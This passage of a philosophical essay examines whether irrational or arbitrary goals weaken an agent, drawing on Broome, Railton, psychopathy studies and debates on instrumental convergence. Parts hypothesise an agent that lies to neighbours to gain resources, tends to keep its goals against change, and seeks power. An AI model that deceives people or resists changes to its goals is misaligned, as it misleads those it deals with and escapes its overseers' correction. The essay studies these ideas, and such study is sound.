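Money pumps seem to support the separation view, because the candidate's trouble comes from how the preferences fit together. One can see the cycle without deciding whether prestige is worth more than money. An argument in John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) threatens this view. The paper distinguishes two kinds of followers of Hume, both of whom hold that no single preference is irrational by itself. An *extreme Humean* adds no further requirements, while a *moderate Humean* holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cyclic ones.

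In Broome's example, a man named Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice can defend them, as Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, he ranks four outcomes in a consistent order, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

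This defence is often reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one to leave the big one for the host. Most people would call the guest polite rather than inconsistent.

But anyone can use the same defence. The candidate in the dean's office could say that getting a full professorship instead of an associate one is a different outcome from getting it instead of an assistant one. Without a limit on such distinctions, every apparent cycle disappears, and the rule against cycles forbids nothing. Broome considers two ways to limit them. We could count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, or allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference. Both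 require a standard for what people may rationally prefer, which a follower of Hume can't accept, so Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

If Broome is right, whether we judge an agent coherent depends on which preferences we judge reasonable. An opponent of the separation view might then try to show that an agent with a goal judged irrational is incoherent, and therefore open to exploitation.

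The Tuesday man shows why this would not work. Suppose the correct standard says that the day of the week can't justify a preference between two equally severe pains. Broome's first remedy then treats severe pain on Tuesday and severe pain on Wednesday as the same outcome. The man whose indifference lasts prefers severe pain on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to severe pain on Wednesday. His preferences are then contradictory, because he ranks a single outcome both above and below mild pain on Wednesday.

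But nobody can make money from this contradiction. If he starts with severe pain on Wednesday, he will pay up to 7 dollars to exchange it for mild pain on Wednesday, and then up to 3 dollars to exchange that for severe pain on Tuesday. To repeat these trades, the hospital has to get him back to severe pain on Wednesday, and he won't agree to that for less than 10 dollars, which is the most he could have paid. We may have good reasons for calling the two severe pains the same outcome, but he trades as if they were different.

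### Replies to Broome

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking about Maurice's reasons. If Maurice cares about how it would look to refuse a mountaineering trip, his preferences are consistent. If he hasn't noticed the apparent cycle, or has noticed it but cares only about the destinations, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test compares mountaineering with staying at home instead of going to Rome, a choice nobody could ever offer him.

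Mamou objects that this tests the wrong comparison for some people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for another reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as his, yet she would fail the test. To be fair to her, Dreier would have to ask about many more comparisons that could never arise.

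Mamou's own reply, in *Topoi*, is that decision theory applies only once someone has described the choice, and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about the three destinations, his preferences are cyclic. If he also cares about looking like a coward, a description with three outcomes is incomplete, and the complete one contains no cycle. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is complete, so Mamou thinks Broome's argument doesn't refute the moderate Humean, whose claim is about preferences within a given description.

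This moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, as Mamou partly admits. He thinks philosophers need a separate theory of how to describe choices, and he allows that an argument like Broome's might succeed there. Gustafsson sides with Broome and counts outcomes as different only if people may rationally care about the difference. He says that Maurice may care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that another option was available. Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. The money-pump argument therefore relies partly on judgements about what is worth caring about.

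We can often choose between descriptions of Maurice, though, by checking which one predicts what he will do. If he cares about not looking like a coward, we can expect him to accept a parachute jump when the alternative is staying at home, and to stay at home when the alternative is a flower show. If we have to invent a new distinction after every choice he makes, our description predicts nothing. This test doesn't show whether his concern with cowardice is rational, but a travel agent who wants his business doesn't need to know that.

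### Measuring power by its effects

The same difficulty affects attempts to recognise a powerful agent by its coherence. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the scores apply to whole histories of actions. We can simply give the highest score to whatever the agent did. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that the description can fit even an "agent" that does nothing.

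We can avoid much of this by looking at what an agent brings about. The candidate who has paid the dean 60 dollars may insist that a full professorship after three trades is a new and better outcome than a full professorship before them. The preferences then no longer form a cycle, but the candidate still has 60 dollars less to spend. A bank balance, a count of blades of grass and the number of buildings still standing don't depend on how the agent describes its choices.

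An observer still has to decide which effects to count, and will probably give more weight to money and buildings than to the number of times the agent stood on its left foot. This is a judgement about what matters to people who may have to deal with the agent, not about what the agent may rationally want, so Broome's problem doesn't return in its original form.

Effects alone are a poor guide to competence, because an agent may have inherited its power. To test competence, we need to describe the agent's goal beforehand, then see whether it keeps achieving that goal when conditions change or someone gets in its way. An agent whose goal is to count blades of grass, for example, would pass if it found another park after the council locked the gates of the first.

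### Whether the Tuesday man is bad at avoiding suffering

The man whose indifference lasts pays a dollar to suffer 10 units of pain when he could have suffered 3 for free. Someone might object that this alone proves he is a bad planner. If we asked him to minimise the suffering in his whole life, he would apparently do very badly, because he would accept a lot of pain on Tuesdays to avoid a little on other days.

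But his goal is to minimise his suffering on the other six days, and he has reduced that from 3 units to zero. A racing cyclist whose training makes her legs sore is also bad at minimising soreness, but this doesn't show that she can't plan. To test the Tuesday man's ability to minimise lifetime suffering, we would have to give him a motive to do it. If the hospital paid him to schedule other patients' operations so that they suffered as little as possible, he could choose 3 units of suffering over 10 as well as anyone.

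The objection would be right about a man who wants to suffer as little as possible over his lifetime but forgets to include Tuesdays when he adds up the pain. On Monday he might make the same booking as the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. We could tell them apart by showing them the total with Tuesdays included. The forgetful man would change his appointment, while the indifferent man would keep his because he already knew the total.

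The indifferent man's choices may also interfere with things he does care about, such as running a company. If severe pain kept him from working every Tuesday, he would lose a seventh of his time, and he might be too tired to do much on Wednesdays. He would have to weigh these losses against the pain he avoids on other days. A good planner with his preferences would sometimes choose the Wednesday appointment for the sake of the company.

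### Which defects cost an agent power

An odd but stable goal does not make an agent less competent. The grass counter, Indy and Chappell's man can all learn, plan and act, and a rival will find no special weakness in their preferences. Their goals may still take a lot of time or resources to pursue, as the Tuesday man's do if he loses a day's work each week, and other people may refuse to help. Worthy goals can have the same drawbacks.

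Shifting goals weaken an agent when it undoes its own work or spends resources reversing its own decisions. The damage is greatest when the shifts affect its main project and it can neither predict them nor commit itself in advance to a plan. A rival who knows when the shifts happen can time an attack to exploit them. For example, if a man wants to knock down his own defensive wall every Tuesday, his enemies can wait until it is down before they attack.

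Anyone who can discover an agent's cyclic preferences and control what it is offered can exploit it, even if none of the options is foolish or wicked. A philanthropist might prefer funding hospitals to funding schools, schools to wells, and wells to hospitals. A dishonest adviser could charge her a fee for each switch, leaving her less money to give away. An agent that only wanted to count blades of grass would not lose money this way if its preferences were consistent.

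A goal that rests on a false belief is a weakness of another kind. Suppose a man digs up his garden because he believes there is treasure under it. He may dig efficiently, but he will find nothing, and a swindler can sell him fake maps. If he gives up the belief after a few empty holes, he loses only some time. If he protects it by deciding that the neighbours moved the treasure and the surveyor is lying, he will also have false beliefs about other people, which will make him worse at many other things. Hume allowed us to call a desire like his unreasonable, because he wants to dig only as a means to treasure that isn't there. If he wanted the holes for their own sake, he would not be making this mistake, and digging would achieve his goal.

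Finally, pursuing some goals damages the abilities an agent needs to achieve them. Armstrong's agent that wants to be less efficient has such a goal, and so does a person who wants above all to be drunk. How much this protects other people depends on when the damage happens. A man who wants to ruin his own mind this afternoon is unlikely to be a threat tomorrow. But if he wants to burn down a city first, he has reason to keep his mind intact until he has done it.

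## Whether planning and deceiving require moral understanding

A rival can't use trades to drain a grass counter's money if its preferences are stable and consistent. But the grass counter still has to deal with people. It may need a neighbour to lend it a machine and the council to leave the park gates open, and it will do better if nobody asks too many questions. Some philosophers suspect that an agent learns to handle people in much the same way as it learns to recognise cruelty and unfairness. If so, an agent with no sense of what matters would also be worse at planning and lying. This is a claim about how abilities develop, so we can look for evidence of it in people.

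### One root for two abilities

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the ability to respond appropriately to evidence may have a "root connection" to the ability to respond appropriately to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as someone getting hurt. If so, an engineer could not remove the second ability from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

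Railton bases this partly on how children learn. An infant can get very little for itself, so it has to predict the people who look after it. By nine months, babies can infer from people's behavior what they are trying to do, and a few months later they can connect means with goals. An infant may begin by using its own mind as a model of other minds, but it predicts better once it represents other people's mental states separately from its own. Children gradually learn that others can want different things, and later that others can have false beliefs. Railton compares this to how foraging animals build a map of their surroundings that doesn't depend on where they are standing. Children also watch how people treat third parties to decide whom to learn from. At three or four, they will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

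This explains how a child could learn in detail what is good and bad for other people just by trying to predict them. A torturer needs this knowledge too. To become morally sensitive, the child must also give other people's interests some weight, which Railton treats as a separate step. He says an artificial system could have a kind of empathy without feelings if it became good at modelling what others want and also gave their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. Apparently, a system could become good at this modelling without giving those goals such weight.

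Railton's other argument is about groups. He accepts that some people with *Machiavellian* personalities, who manipulate others for their own advantage, are quite intelligent and do well for a long time. But he thinks they do well by exploiting a community others have built, and that it is harder to build a community that gains knowledge well. In trust games, where players do better together if they can rely on each other, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the strategy economists call rational. No known human community mostly plays this way, and the communities that work together best depart from it the most. Railton also imagines self-driving cars that are learning to handle unfamiliar roads, which would learn much faster by sharing their data than by each using its own to gain an advantage over the others.

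A selfish agent among other selfish agents would have this problem, but a grass counter might not. It can read what people publish about machinery without contributing anything. If it could copy itself, and each copy wanted grass counted no matter which of them did the counting, the copies would share everything they learned. They would cooperate because they had the same goal, whether or not the goal was good. Railton observes that governments and corporations can plan, make agreements and solve very hard problems without having feelings, and that their aims may differ from ours.

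As Dung points out, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Railton's hypothesis suggests at most that systems will usually acquire moral abilities as they become very intelligent. Even then, they might not care about the moral judgments those abilities let them make. Dung makes the same argument against the idea that a general reasoner would reject an arbitrary goal.

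### Values as filters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a different argument against separating intelligence from values. An animal that eats a poisonous berry may die, but an animal that dislikes bitter tastes will spit the berry out first. The dislike stands in for natural selection by making the animal reject the berry before it does harm, and the paper calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". The bitter taste is both an evaluation and a prediction, because it is unpleasant and signals illness. Vision works in a similar way, picking out dangers and opportunities and ignoring most of the background. According to the paper, values are therefore filters that pick out what is relevant to an organism.

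An agent without such filters would face the *frame problem*, which is that nobody can examine every sequence of events that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside the chessboard offers far more possibilities. If a paperclip maker tried to remove everything that might get in its way, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and computer viruses. It would also have to consider how its solutions interacted, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust. The paper concludes that an agent that subordinated everything to one goal would be overwhelmed. People cope because they have many values that partly conflict, so the crack of a twig can make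 fear override hunger.

The paper is right that no agent can consider everything, but this is also true of someone who runs a kitchen for the hungry, who has to deal with termites and rust and copes by ignoring whatever is unlikely to matter. Chess programs don't examine every sequence of moves either. They estimate which positions are promising, and they play better than any person even though their only goal is to win. The paper replies that such shortcuts usually work only for one type of problem. An agent with a single final goal would therefore need many of them, but it could learn them from experience. The grass counter might learn to be wary of rain and of sellers who demand cash, and it would have a reason to stay wary because wet machines and dishonest sellers reduce the amount of grass it can count.

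The filters that evolution produced also have little to do with morality. They helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and hunger and fear help a murderer as much as anyone else. So even if every real intelligence has many values, they may not be good ones. At most, the argument counts against an agent that cares about grass and has no other reactions, but not against a frightened, curious and hungry agent that cares about grass more than anything else. The paper makes a similar claim about language models, which learn facts and values from the same texts.

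### What a liar needs to know

The neighbour would lend a machine to someone feeding the hungry but not to someone counting grass, so the grass counter has an obvious reason to lie. To lie well, it has to know that the neighbour cares about hunger. It should also know what a real charity looks like, what the neighbour is likely to ask, and how they will react if they discover the lie.

Some people argue that a sufficiently good liar would have to be moral. They assume that there are moral truths, that nobody can fully grasp these truths without being moved to act on them, and that the truths influence human behaviour so much that nobody can predict people accurately without grasping them. An agent planning to harm people on a large scale would have to predict how they would resist, so it would come to grasp these truths and lose its willingness to harm them. Even on these assumptions, the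 agent would not need to predict resistance if nobody would notice its plan until it was too late, or if it were already so powerful that resistance made no difference.

The argument also relies on the word "grasp", which can mean at least three things. The grass counter might *know* that its neighbour thinks hunger is terrible. It might *judge* that the neighbour is right. Or it might *care* about hungry people. Lying to the neighbour plainly requires knowing what the neighbour thinks, but it's much less clear that it requires agreeing with the neighbour or caring about hungry people.

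An atheist who often cooks for religious friends can learn which foods they refuse, and with enough practice can predict what they will say about a dish they have never seen, without believing that any food is forbidden. Morality is more complicated than a diet, and perhaps the easiest way to predict what decent people will say about a new case is to work out the right answer, just as the easiest way to predict a good accountant's total is to add up the column. This is a reason to expect a very capable liar to be good at moral reasoning. But people also make moral mistakes, and the liar has to predict those too. If the neighbour believes that the hungry have only themselves to blame, a story about feeding them won't persuade the neighbour to hand over the machine, however bad hunger really is.

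Caring about others might still help an agent plan and deceive in practice. People often understand each other by sharing each other's feelings, and someone who feels nothing for others may misread them. *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham 2011) examines the philosopher Iris Murdoch's strong version of this claim, that accurate understanding depends on moral responsiveness. But a person who cares about someone may feel too guilty to lie to them, or may lie and then confess. We can't tell which effect is larger without empirical evidence.

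A person can know enough to avoid trouble without understanding what is wrong with causing it. Levy observes that a psychopath may not understand the distinctive harm involved in causing someone distress, but is entirely capable of understanding that the law forbids some actions. Knowing that theft is illegal is enough for a thief to take steps to avoid being caught, such as wearing gloves.

### The dispute about psychopaths

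Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsivity. Philosophers became interested in it partly because of a dispute about where morality comes from. *Moral rationalists* hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, while *sentimentalists* hold that moral judgement depends on emotion. If psychopaths reason perfectly well and only lack certain emotions, they seem to be a counterexample to rationalism. Zarpentine notes that philosophers often cite them as possible examples of fully rational amoralists.

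The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses psychopaths to support sentimentalism. According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology think tank, he argues that rational Martians with different emotions would probably not share our moral norms, and that they would not be making an intellectual mistake. His evidence is that psychopaths seem not to distinguish rules that depend on someone's authority from rules that don't. Most children do, saying that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it but that hitting another child would still be wrong. The evidence that psychopaths miss this distinction is mixed.

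Rationalists have answered in several ways. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, so a rationalist can explain their immorality as well as a sentimentalist can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that rationalism is compatible with the evidence about psychopaths cited in an argument against it. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, instead says that emotions are involved in responding to reasons, and draws on work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. Gary Watson, whose main concern is whether psychopaths are responsible for their actions, describes them as capable of "a complex mode of reflective agency".

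These philosophers ask whether and why psychopaths fail to respond to moral reasons, which is a different question from whether psychopaths can carry out a plan. If Maibom is right, we might expect them to carry out plans badly. If Coates is right, their ability to plan depends on whether they lack the emotions that planning requires or only those that morality requires. A psychopath who planned brilliantly would be a problem for rationalists who think that one faculty does all of our practical reasoning, but not for those who think, as Bostrom supposes for the sake of argument, that moral insight requires its own faculty.

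### Intelligence and planning

Railton offers psychopathy as suggestive evidence for his root connection. He cites research indicating that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. He thinks these deficits help explain why psychopaths struggle to keep to long-term plans.

The most widely used test of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An interviewer talks to the person, reads their file, and rates them from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, for a total of up to 40. One group of items covers *interpersonal and affective* traits, such as charm, lying and lack of empathy. The other covers *lifestyle and antisocial* traits, such as irresponsibility and a varied criminal record. This second group also includes impulsivity and a lack of long-term goals, so using the total score to test whether psychopaths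 plan badly would be partly circular. The first group is a better test of Railton's hypothesis.

Psychopathy has little relationship to intelligence, although early descriptions credited psychopaths with good intelligence and films have portrayed them as criminal masterminds. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies with 46,784 participants and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that the most psychopathic people were always the least intelligent.) If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 48 per cent of the more psychopathic half of the population would have above-average intelligence, compared with about 52 per cent of the other half. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*,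 which draws on 143 studies, also covers narcissism and Machiavellianism, and finds that none of the three is meaningfully related to intelligence. So the Machiavellians whom Railton treats as an exception are, on average, about as intelligent as other people.

Intelligence tests don't measure everything a planner needs. Psychologists use the term *executive functions* for abilities such as planning, holding back an automatic response, switching between tasks and keeping information in mind. Burghart et al., in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants. Psychopathy was associated with a deficit of 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.50 in planning. If two groups differed by 0.50 standard deviations, only about 31 per cent of the weaker group would score above the stronger group's average.

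This seems to be weaker evidence for Railton than it first appears, mainly because nearly all of the planning deficit is associated with the lifestyle and antisocial traits. Burghart et al. also found signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and they think the true deficit is probably smaller. The table gives correlations for intelligence and for reading other people's minds, and differences in standard deviations for the other abilities. Doubling a correlation this small gives the approximate difference in standard deviations.

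| Ability | All psychopathic traits | Interpersonal and affective traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (correlation) | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Planning | −0.50 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Holding back a response | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Reading other people's minds (correlation) | −0.126 | −0.130 | −0.112 |

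The figure for planning, −0.12, is small enough to be due to chance. Burghart et al. conclude that the deficits are linked more to antisocial behaviour and poor self-control than to psychopathic personality itself. In studies whose questionnaires also measured *boldness*, a mixture of fearlessness and social confidence, bold people had slightly better working memory than others. The evidence about women is more limited because they made up only about a quarter of the participants, and the deficits were larger in samples that included more of them.

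Studies of prisoners broadly agree. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, tested 811 men. In one test, the men had to build towers in as few moves as possible within a time limit, and no group of psychopathic traits clearly predicted how well they did. Men with more antisocial traits were worse at holding back automatic responses, though. In *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, 214 men did a different planning task, and those with more of the lifestyle traits of psychopathy spent less time thinking before they began. We would expect this from impulsive people, and it doesn't suggest they were unable to plan.

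Railton's view gets some support from the findings on affective traits, which include callousness and lack of remorse and so are the closest to a lack of moral concern. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that these traits were associated with slightly lower intelligence and the interpersonal traits with slightly higher intelligence, which may be why the two together show almost no correlation with intelligence. In Rodriguez and colleagues' sample, men with more affective traits also did a little worse at explaining proverbs and thinking of words, but these results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if callousness and low intelligence go together, we don't know whether one causes the other or whether something else, such as a neglected childhood, contributes to both.

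### Reading people and lying to them

The grass counter's lie depends on understanding what is in the neighbour's mind, so the most relevant studies are of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with a total of 7,463 participants. In one common test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. Other tests ask about characters in stories or films, such as whether someone has made an embarrassing remark without realising it.

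People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on these tasks, with a correlation of −0.126. This is one of the few results that are stronger for the interpersonal and affective traits than for the antisocial ones, as we would expect if Railton's hypothesis were true. But both that difference and the overall effect are very small. With a correlation of this size, about 46 per cent of the more psychopathic half of the population would be better than average at reading minds. Song and colleagues also mention that people with depression or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder have larger deficits on such tasks, and few people would conclude from this that depressed people don't care about others.

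The psychologist James Blair proposed a popular theory that psychopaths have trouble feeling what others feel, and so trouble learning to associate harmful acts with a victim's distress, but are relatively good at inferring what others think. Song and colleagues found small deficits in inferring both thoughts and feelings, which counts against this theory. Most of the individual studies were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably, which helps explain why they disagree.

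Lying well takes verbal skill as well as skill at reading people. Rodriguez and colleagues expected manipulative men to be good with words, and found that they were. In one test, men named as many words as they could that began with a given letter. A typical man scored around 9, and scores were about 0.45 higher for each extra point on an eight-point scale of interpersonal traits. Men who rated higher on that scale also did better at explaining proverbs and at holding back automatic verbal responses. The effects were modest, and all the psychopathic traits and the men's ages together accounted for under 7 per cent of the variation in the word test.

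The checklist records how much people lie and manipulate, not how often they get away with it, so it doesn't show that psychopaths are skilful liars. A man who lies constantly and badly would get a high rating, and his prison file might contain many of his failed lies. Thinking of words quickly would help a liar whose story was challenged, but it would also help an honest witness. To measure skill at lying, we would have to ask people to tell both lies and truths to listeners who had a reason to catch them out, and compare how often the listeners believed the lies and the truths.

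### People the studies miss

Researchers often recruit psychopaths in prison because they are easy to find there. Rodriguez and colleagues cite estimates that 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners meet the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with less than 1 per cent of the general population. But a prison is a poor place to look for people who plan their crimes well. Suppose there are 100 equally callous criminals, half of them good planners and half bad. If the police catch 10 of the good planners and 30 of the bad ones, three quarters of those in prison will be bad planners, even though callousness had no effect on planning.

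The choice of comparison group can make this worse. One of the studies reviewed in *Prison brain?* compared 60 prisoners with 32 university students on a test of how well they could think of words, and found a difference of as much as 1.09 standard deviations. Students differ from prisoners in education and much else, so we can't attribute the difference in scores to the prisoners' morals. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* reports that earlier research linked antisocial behaviour in general to deficits of 0.62 to 1.09 standard deviations. These are much larger than the deficits Burghart et al. found for psychopathy, which suggests that the people who get into trouble most are not always those who care least about others.

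We can reduce the bias by comparing psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, who were also caught, or by studying people outside prison. An earlier review, which left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, found no relationship between psychopathy and intelligence. In Burghart et al.'s analysis, whether the participants were offenders made no clear difference to the results. The deficit in reading minds was, if anything, larger outside prison, with a correlation of −0.170 compared with −0.107. So the small deficits don't all come from testing people who got caught. But most volunteers outside prison are only mildly psychopathic, and swindlers who have never been caught have little reason to answer questionnaires about cheating.

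### A disorder is not a final goal

Psychopathy is also an imperfect test because psychopaths don't usually have strange goals. A psychopath may want money, sex and admiration, as many other people do, but he cares unusually little about the people he hurts to get them. Studies of psychopaths can therefore help show whether a lack of moral concern makes people worse at planning, but they provide very little evidence about people who want something senseless.

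Anorexia nervosa and addiction are more like the grass counter's case, because each can organise a person's life around one aim. Someone with anorexia may keep to a severely restricted diet for years and invent excuses for missing meals. Someone addicted to heroin may have to raise money and find a seller every day while avoiding the police. Both can involve planning and lying for something that greatly harms the person.

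However, neither person's *final* goal has to be senseless. A woman who starves herself may have the ordinary wish to feel in control of her life and be wrong about how to achieve it. A man who uses heroin may be trying to avoid the misery of withdrawal. Many people with these conditions also wish they didn't have them, so they struggle against themselves, which an agent devoted to counting grass would not do. Hunger and drugs can also damage concentration and judgement, so if a starving woman plans badly, the cause may be hunger rather than a bad goal. In this respect she is like Armstrong's agent whose goal makes it less efficient, and unlike an agent that counts grass and eats properly.

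### Human brains and other minds

If better studies found that people without moral concern are nearly always poor planners, this would be good evidence about humans, but it might not apply to every possible agent. Perhaps the parts of the human brain that make us care about others also help us imagine our own future, so that damage to one ability damages the other. A mind with a different structure could have either ability without the other.

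Human childhood might also link concern for others to skill at planning and deceiving, even though the skills themselves don't require that concern. Children learn a great deal from people who like them. A callous child who hurts his playmates may have fewer friends and less patient teachers, and so learn less about people and everything else. If callous adults did slightly worse on tests for this reason, the cause would be the lessons they missed, not their lack of concern. An agent that could learn about people by reading millions of their letters and novels would not need to be liked in order to learn.

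## Whether strange goals still call for resources and power

An agent that can plan, learn and lie could probably get rich, but it might not try. Rawls's grass counter, who earns his living by solving mathematical problems, could presumably make a fortune. But he enjoys only the counting, so once he has paid for food and rent, more mathematics would just take time away from it. An agent that wants as many blades as possible counted within 100 days, by whatever means, has a reason to earn money first. The two goals seem equally pointless, and the agents may be equally able, but only the second wants more money than it needs to live on.

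Whether an agent with a goal judged irrational could gather resources well depends on its competence and opportunities, but whether it would try depends on what it wants. An agent that could seize a city but has no use for one is much less of a threat than an equally capable agent that needs the land.

### Why different goals can call for the same means

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, and is more likely to keep working towards it if the goal doesn't change. Better thinking leads to better decisions, and technology and resources help with almost anything that has to be built.

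An agent can seek survival and wealth to further its goals without enjoying being alive or rich. Bostrom points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of goals do it to avoid trouble.

He allows many exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. One with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. And an agent that starts late may find nothing worth taking if rivals already hold all the resources within reach.

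In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be *useful* to many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to *pursue* them. Gallow objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

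In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the first claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, if a lottery ticket raises an agent's chance of buying a counting machine by one in ten million, we might hesitate to say that buying the ticket promotes the goal of counting grass.

### Which features of a goal matter

Some goals take few resources to satisfy. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop new technology, you would wait longer for the milk.

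An agent with a modest goal may still want a lot of resources, though. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the agent gave up nothing it cared about by checking, it would have no reason to stop. An agent that was content to be 99 per cent sure would stop soon. So the resources an agent wants depend on whether some level of certainty would satisfy it, as well as on how much it is trying to make.

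Whether an agent seeks resources also depends on how far into the future its goal extends. At the rates in the 100-day example, earning the machine is worthwhile only for an agent that cares about at least the next 23 days. An agent that cared only about this week's total would count by hand. In a 2025 essay on when to worry about power-seeking by AI, Carlsmith makes a similar point about a program that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. More computing power might help the program, but it may not have time to steal any.

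An agent can also dislike what it would have to do to gain power. Carlsmith describes an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars, but she would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

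Suppose she values keeping her job at 50, a successful theft at 90 and a failed one at 0. With an even chance of success, attempting the theft would be worth 45, so she would stay honest. At 60 per cent, it would be worth 54, and she would try it. The calculation would not change whether she wanted the money to open a hospital or to pay people to count grass, provided these numbers stayed the same.

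### An agent with random desires

If we know nothing about an agent's goal, we can't look up these features. Gallow asks what we could still predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He represents the desires as a score for each complete way the world could turn out, and makes three assumptions about the scores:

- On average, we expect no outcome to score higher than any other.
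- A score is as likely to fall a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning some of the scores tells us nothing about the rest.

For some of his results, he also assumes that all the scores follow the same bell curve. The outcomes include Sia's own choices, so Sia might care about its actions as well as their consequences. For instance, an agent that loved calculating the digits of pi might hate to stop calculating in order to conquer anyone.

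Given any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is true even if one option is to build a power station and the other is to dance. But when there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to others, some choices become more likely. A small decision tree, simplified from one of Gallow's, shows how this happens:

- Take prize A now, and the game ends.
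- Wait, and then choose one of three other prizes:
  - prize B
  - prize C
  - prize D

Sia takes A only if it likes A best of the four options. The chance of that is 1 in 4, so the chance that Sia waits is 3 in 4. This is a bias towards choices that leave more options for later.

Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will choose between two prizes, and changing its desires would make it choose the first. Changing them leads to one fixed outcome, while keeping them lets it pick whichever of two outcomes it likes better. If the scores it gives outcomes are drawn from a bell curve, it keeps its desires about two times in three.

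Sia also tends to avoid leaving things to chance. The value of a coin toss between an outcome it loves and one it hates lies somewhere in between, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be its best option. This effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance and a 29 per cent chance of choosing the one that leaves most. He also proves that, given any three options, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each one.

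Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia is more likely to choose something than if it picked at random from the list. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either.

He also denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, and all the others start with roulette. If nothing else distinguishes the plans, an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play roulette.

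Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. New technology may even leave more to chance, because its results are hard to foresee. He concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it at best weakly supports the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

### Two objections to the random draw

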